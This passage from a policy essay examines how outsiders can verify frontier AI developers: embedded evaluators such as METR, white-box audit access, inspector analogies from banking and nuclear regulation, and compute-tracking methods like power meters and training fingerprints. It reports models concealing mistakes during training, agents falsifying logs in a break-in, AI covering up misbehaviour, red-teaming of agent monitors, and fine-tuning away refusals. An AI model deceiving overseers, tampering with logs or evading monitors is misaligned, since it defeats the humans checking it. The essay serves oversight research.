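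春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, compares METR's access with that of Anthropic's risk team. This differs considerably from earlier reviews. METR explains that when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it relied on internal documents that the company shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic chose those documents, whereas someone who can search the company's systems can also find documents that nobody thought, or wanted, to hand over.

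The first results from this closer access appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

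Redactions made for a narrow purpose can therefore remove a lot. A regulator could avoid the problem by reading the full report under a duty of secrecy, but these private agreements give no regulator that right.

Shorter visits have produced more concrete findings. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did it at OpenAI. Both uncovered several new vulnerabilities. This is verification in the strict sense, because the visitors used their own attacks to test the companies' claims that they monitored their agents.

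METR has also tried an assessment designed to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what companies are releasing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. However, the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

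### Three dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

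The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported that month. Korbak described being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

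Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what sensitive information employees share, even with evaluators it has invited. But an employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may say nothing. An agreement could reduce this risk by stating in advance which employees may speak to evaluators without a manager present, and about what.

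California's SB 53 offers limited help, because it protects reports to certain authorities and METR is not one of them. An employee could therefore have clearer legal protection for a formal complaint to the state than for an ordinary conversation with a METR evaluator working inside the company.

### What further access lets an evaluator establish

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result of a black-box test. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations may not reflect how it reached those answers.

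Black-box tests also share the sampling limits of China's question tests. White-box access offers ways to look for rare failures directly.

An evaluator who wants to know whether any prompt can make a model write malicious code can use an account to try one prompt after another. If they have the weights, they can calculate how changing each part of a prompt would affect the probability of the model writing malicious code, make the most promising change, and repeat. This search can find prompts that no person would think of.

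The evaluator can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing. If the model then writes the code, its earlier refusals hid an ability it already had or could easily acquire. If it still fails after a serious attempt, that is better evidence of inability than a refusal.

Access to internal computations helps evaluators when a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can look for the pattern of activity that accompanies this recognition, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this for its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. Testers without this access can write more realistic tests, but they cannot suppress the activity directly.

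Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, training data and internal test results. Auditors can use these materials to answer different questions than they can by examining the model itself.

| Access to | What an evaluator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finished service | How it answers the questions tried | Rare failures and earlier versions |
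| The weights | Abilities hidden behind refusals; some effects of test recognition | How the behaviour arose |
| Training records and saved earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared, what the developer rewarded, which tests the model failed | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal tools and logs | What the model does in-house and whether safeguards are switched on | Anything the logs do not capture |
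| Employees | Why the company accepted a risk and where to find missing records | Whether people feel free to speak |

Training records matter most for the months before launch. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, models concealed mistakes. A tester who has only the finished weights may find that this behaviour has gone, but cannot tell whether the developer removed its cause or taught the model to hide it better. Saved versions of the model and the record of rewards would help the tester distinguish the two. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a call for third-party assessments of training runs, as well as Apollo's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with versions saved before its release.

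Researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large model, so a white-box test that finds no dangerous pattern does not prove that none exists. White-box tests may also overstate the danger of a closed model, since ordinary users cannot carry out attacks that require the weights. Those attacks still matter if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

The records may be false even when the company is honest. In the July break-in, for example, the agents falsified logs. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. An evaluator who reads the logs therefore needs to check that the model could not edit them.

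### Objections to deeper access

Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk that the weights will leak. METR's own record shows that this concern is reasonable. In 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing computers, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or through controlled interfaces, so that the weights never leave the company. Anthropic does something similar by supplying METR's team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

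This protects the weights better than it protects ideas. An evaluator who learns an efficient training method can't forget it, and METR and Apollo Research work with competing companies. Confidentiality agreements help, as would a rule against joining a competitor soon afterwards. But a company can call an embarrassing fact a trade secret. A regulator or court with access to the full text could judge whether such a claim is valid, whereas METR can only disclose that something was redacted.

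Deep access also takes staff time. Anthropic has said that an early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support. This is a weak objection for the largest companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a handful of evaluators is likely to cost far less. The burden would be heavier for a small developer, which is an argument for limiting the requirement to the most capable models.

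The most serious doubts concern independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's team depends on Anthropic for its access, equipment and desks.

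METR has published findings that its hosts might have preferred to avoid, including vulnerabilities in their monitoring and the extent of Anthropic's redactions, which suggests that its ties to the companies haven't silenced it. But both companies had agreed to those exercises, so they don't show how a company would react to a finding that threatened an important launch. METR previously said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

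Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Tests of unreleased models are hard to repeat because a second evaluator needs the company to have preserved the version that the first one examined.

A SecureBio employee, commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wanted the US government to mandate that external evaluators be allowed to test models before release, noting that otherwise each company decides. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment.

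### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two may have similar daily routines, but their legal positions are very different.

US banking law (section 481 of title 12 of the US Code) lets federal examiners make a "thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can fine the bank, remove managers or order it to stop. The bank cannot end the examination or control what the agency reads, although the agency keeps most of what it learns confidential.

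Nuclear plants are closer to the licensing model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before it operates, and it stations its own inspectors there. Its rules (10 CFR 50.70) give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". That sounds much like the access Anthropic has given METR. But the same rules prohibit plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, and the commission can suspend the plant's licence. Other rules prohibit retaliation against workers who report safety concerns to the commission.

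Nuclear inspectors also check a plant against a licence, whose conditions the operator cannot change alone. METR mostly has Anthropic's own commitments to check against. If it found a serious violation, it could publish a redacted report but could not stop the training run.

The commission pays its inspectors and recovers the cost through compulsory fees, so a plant can't save money by choosing a more lenient inspector. It also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, to keep them from growing too close to its staff. An AI regulator could adopt both practices without understanding neural networks any better than it does now.

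Inspectors who have legal powers may not use them. In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, reviewed its own supervision of Wells Fargo, where employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. Its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints linked to the bank's sales practices. They had all the access they needed but did not follow up the complaints properly, and the abuses continued for years.

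Company-hosted evaluators have advantages over a new government team because they already have technical expertise, can start without legislation and may publish more than a bank supervisor could. A legislature could keep these advantages by accrediting the same organisations, guaranteeing their access and giving a public agency their full reports. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead send in government evaluators, while the companies would still appoint the auditors promised under the White House Accord.

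### The five questions

1. Who is covered? The arrangements cover companies that volunteer. Anthropic has admitted six METR staff, and OpenAI has agreements with four organisations. A developer that refuses all outside evaluators breaks no law by doing so.

2. When does the duty start? There is no legal duty, but evaluators can start during training and continue through in-house use. They need not wait for a launch.

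3. What reaches the regulator? Nothing reaches it by right. Officials can read the public reports, from which the company may have removed important evidence.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? The evaluators can do much of the checking, and they have tested some safeguards with their own attacks. The regulator would have to rely on their work, and the evaluators themselves use systems and logs that the company runs.

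5. What happens if the model is never launched? Evaluators with broad internal access can examine it anyway, including a research model like the one behind the July break-in. The company can still withdraw that access, and no regulator can order it to let them back in.

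## Checking training from outside the company

Evaluators inside a company can stay only as long as the company lets them. Officials could instead look for evidence outside it, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which leave traces. Officials can already find some evidence that a training run took place. Methods for checking whether the run matched what the developer declared are mostly at the research stage, and none of them can show that the resulting model is safe.

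### How the idea developed

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep records that let an inspector check how it had produced that model. Governments would track chip sales to stop anyone from secretly collecting enough unmonitored chips for a large training run. Later that year, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked out how a developer could prove which data a model had learned from.

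*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check the training that developers declare and make sure that nobody is training undeclared models, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper is about treaties between states, but a domestic regulator has the same two tasks. Starting with the chips can also help avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because an official who finds a building full of AI chips knows whom to ask.

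*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Who has the chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records show who could train a large model, but not how buyers use the chips or whether they later move or resell them.

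Cloud companies know more about the customers who rent their chips. They already record the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are connected, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as usable now. In one proposal Ansari describes, a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. It would also verify the customer's identity, as President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order required for foreign customers.

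The Hangzhou laboratory from the earlier examples would appear in these records if it rented its chips, but not if it owned them. If it split the job among several cloud companies, each company would see only part of it.

### Estimating the size of a run

Once an outsider knows roughly how many chips a developer has, the training compute follows from a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time.

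Chips never reach their peak speed in practice because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25.

That is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over half the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York. But an outsider rarely knows what share of their peak performance the chips achieved, or how much of their time went to this model rather than to customers or other experiments. The next table varies both.

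| Share of chip time spent on the run | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 15% | 0.7 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

If the run may have taken only 15 per cent of the chips' time, the outsider cannot say whether it crossed the EU threshold, even with an exact count of the chips. The outsider also cannot be sure whether it crossed the American threshold. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a developer that used 8-bit numbers throughout could have reached 1.2 × 10^26 operations, as could one that trained for six months instead of three.

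Company accounts narrow the range only a little. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. But research includes many experiments besides training any one model.

A log of every job would help more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record the chip-hours, user, model and data for each one. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to show how a company divides its resources, but not whether a particular model crossed a threshold, since 6 per cent of a year's work on 20,000 chips is about 1.5 × 10^25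 operations, more than the EU threshold.

### What satellite images showed at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates its capacity from satellite images and public sources.

Chips turn electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in the images and calculated how much heat they could remove. They excluded one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The four remaining buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that equipment was running, though one of the four buildings was not yet in operation.

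The images do not show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

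An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so the formula applies directly. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and even the low end of the interval gives 1.1 × 10^26. Horinger is therefore probably large enough for a run above the American threshold. This does not show that anyone has carried out such a run there, and Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many users and purposes.

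### Kaplan's correction

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the disclosure under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of its Claude Opus 4 models, at least three times what Nesov now thinks likely for several of them. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic used the slower 16-bit format, got less of the chips' peak speed when serving customers, and trained on less data for the model's size than the guess had assumed. Nesov is a careful outsider who had most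 of the public evidence, but still placed those models above 10^26 operations when they were probably below it.

Rules that depend on this threshold may therefore miss capable models. The main duties in California and New York concern models above it, so they may not cover a smaller model even if its developer has also trained a larger one. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under either law, however capable those models are.

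Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also blames reliance on 10^26 for the fact that the Hugging Face incident escaped regulation. (The California official's explanation in August was that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report.)

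Kaplan's figures are still disclosure, not verification. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, and the outsiders who got the earlier numbers wrong cannot check the new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor how the company divides its computing among different uses, which would come closer to verification.

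### Telling training from other work

A power meter could reduce the uncertainty about how the chips are used. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate at once, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Customers' requests arrive irregularly, so serving them doesn't produce this pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. When the operator did not try to hide its training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter needs only two readings a second and can sit on a building's input cable, outside the operator's control. Operators could hide some runs by disguising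 them, but Kimpson and colleagues found that this made training much more expensive.

A false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods would mean about three a day at every site, so a regulator would need to combine readings over longer periods before acting. The results also come from simulated data centres, and other computing jobs with a regular cycle can set off the detector. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than initial training, since the model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does for customers. Even so, Ansari had found no published error rates for this kind of detection in April, and there are now some that can be tested at a real data centre.

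Sensors closer to the chips provide more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested them on 17 models and found that a single training update can be detected among ordinary requests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. Kimpson and colleagues report 98.2 per cent accuracy with such readings, but much lower accuracy when an operator disguises the work. The operator also controls the chips that produce the readings.

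A tamper-resistant meter built into each chip could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, that would be late 2031 at the earliest and possibly 2034. By then, more companies and countries may be making chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meter.

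### Checking a declaration

Suppose the Hangzhou laboratory declares its training run and agrees to let an inspector check it. The inspection could work like this:

1. Before training, the laboratory gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of its data and code. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that does not reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them.
2. During training, it saves the model at regular intervals and hands over a fingerprint of each saved version.
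3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some intervals at random. The laboratory provides the data, the code and the saved version from the start of each one.
4. The inspector repeats the training for those intervals on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results with the next saved versions.

This would close a gap in China's filing standard, under which a company can show the assessor a clean dataset and train its model on a different one.

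Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud add a test that needs less computation. A model temporarily remembers recent training data better than other data, so an inspector can check a saved version of the model for this effect on the declared data. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. Otherwise it could try many orders and choose one that suited it.

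How much the inspector has to repeat depends on the size of the deception. Say the laboratory saved 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them. If the inspector repeats 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one false interval is about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

If only one interval is falsified, the chance of detecting it falls to 6 per cent, so a developer could hide a small amount of undeclared data, perhaps enough to plant a backdoor. Repeating 60 intervals takes 6 per cent of the original computing, which for the 90-day run above would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for about 108 days.

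The comparison is also inexact because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Small rounding differences build up, and the inspector has to tolerate them. Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods.

Fingerprints also cover only the run the laboratory declared. To look for undeclared runs, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the computing that all declared jobs need with the total estimated from power meters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a related check that compares a declared job with the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip.

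### Why a verified run can still produce a dangerous model

An inspector could confirm every figure in the laboratory's declaration and still know little about what the model can do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must separately work out whether a technical rule, such as a limit on operations, reduces the risk it targets.

Power readings cannot reveal whether a model could help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence about capabilities like this comes mainly from testing the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models had this capability.

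But checks on training can make those tests more trustworthy. Fingerprints let a tester confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer trained and later launched. An inspector with access to the declared data could also search it for the test questions to see whether the developer had trained the model to pass.

| Method | Did a run take place? | Did it match its declaration? | Is the model safe? | Readiness |
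|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and satellite images | Show only whether one was possible | No evidence | No evidence | In use |
| Cloud records | Good evidence for rented chips | Customer and chip-hours only | No evidence | Usable now |
| Power meters | Good evidence for large runs, in simulation | Approximate total of computing | No evidence | Needs trials in real data centres |
| Meters and logs on chips | Strong evidence, if tamper-resistant | Operations, and possibly the weights | No evidence | Years away |
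| Fingerprints and repeated training | Declared runs only | Strong evidence, except for small changes | Helps testers indirectly | Research |
| Tests of the model | The model exists, but its origin is unclear | Little evidence | Partial evidence | In use |

Regulators can also learn about violations from company staff, through whistleblower programmes and interviews. Baker and colleagues consider these methods readier for use than most of the technical ones because they require no new inventions. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

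### Objections and replies

Monitoring can expose secrets. A cloud company's records may reveal that a customer is about to build a new model, and devices that read the traffic between chips could expose the model itself. Baker and colleagues also worry that monitoring would concentrate information and power in whoever runs the system. They would monitor only those who use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Counting chip-hours without reading data addresses the secrecy concern well for cloud records. It is less reassuring for devices attached to the chips, because the equipment needed to protect the data still has to be built and tested.

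A meter on an existing cable is a small expense for a company like Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Trusted clusters and new chips would cost far more, and inspectors could not use them on every run.

Small runs are easy to miss. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an openly published language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly one two-thousandth of Horinger's capacity. A developer could also divide a large run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies groups of about 5,000 chips as a particular difficulty. On the assumptions used above, each group could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Monitoring the largest sites still makes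 sense if dangerous abilities require very large runs.

Algorithmic progress weakens that assumption by reducing the computing that a given ability requires. backslashN thought Kaplan's figures were bad for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous too. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. If that is right, monitoring large clusters still covers the most capable models, though no one knows for how long.

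Some of the progress also comes after initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

A lower threshold would catch more of these models but give the regulator more to watch. The 20,000 chips in the example need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^25. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of a model's abilities and of whether it can escape monitoring, and involve independent evaluators inside the company. A regulator could then use compute to help decide which companies to examine, but would still need access to examine them.

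### The five questions

1. Who is covered? Monitoring could cover anyone who controls thousands of AI chips, whether or not they offer a service. Most of these methods are still proposals, and no general legal duty requires developers to accept them.

2. When does the duty start? A rule could start with the purchase or rental of the chips, before training begins. Meters and cloud records could then provide evidence while training is under way.

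3. What reaches the regulator? Without the developer's help, it could receive sales figures, satellite images, cloud records and power readings. Fingerprints, saved versions and training data would have to come from the developer.

4. Can the regulator check this independently? It can check whether someone has enough chips for a large run, and may soon be able to detect the run itself. It cannot yet reliably check which data and methods the developer used, and it needs the model to test whether the model is dangerous.

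5. What happens if the model is never launched? The chips and the electricity leave the same traces, so the regulator could still learn that someone had probably trained a large model. It would then need legal power to demand the model and the records.
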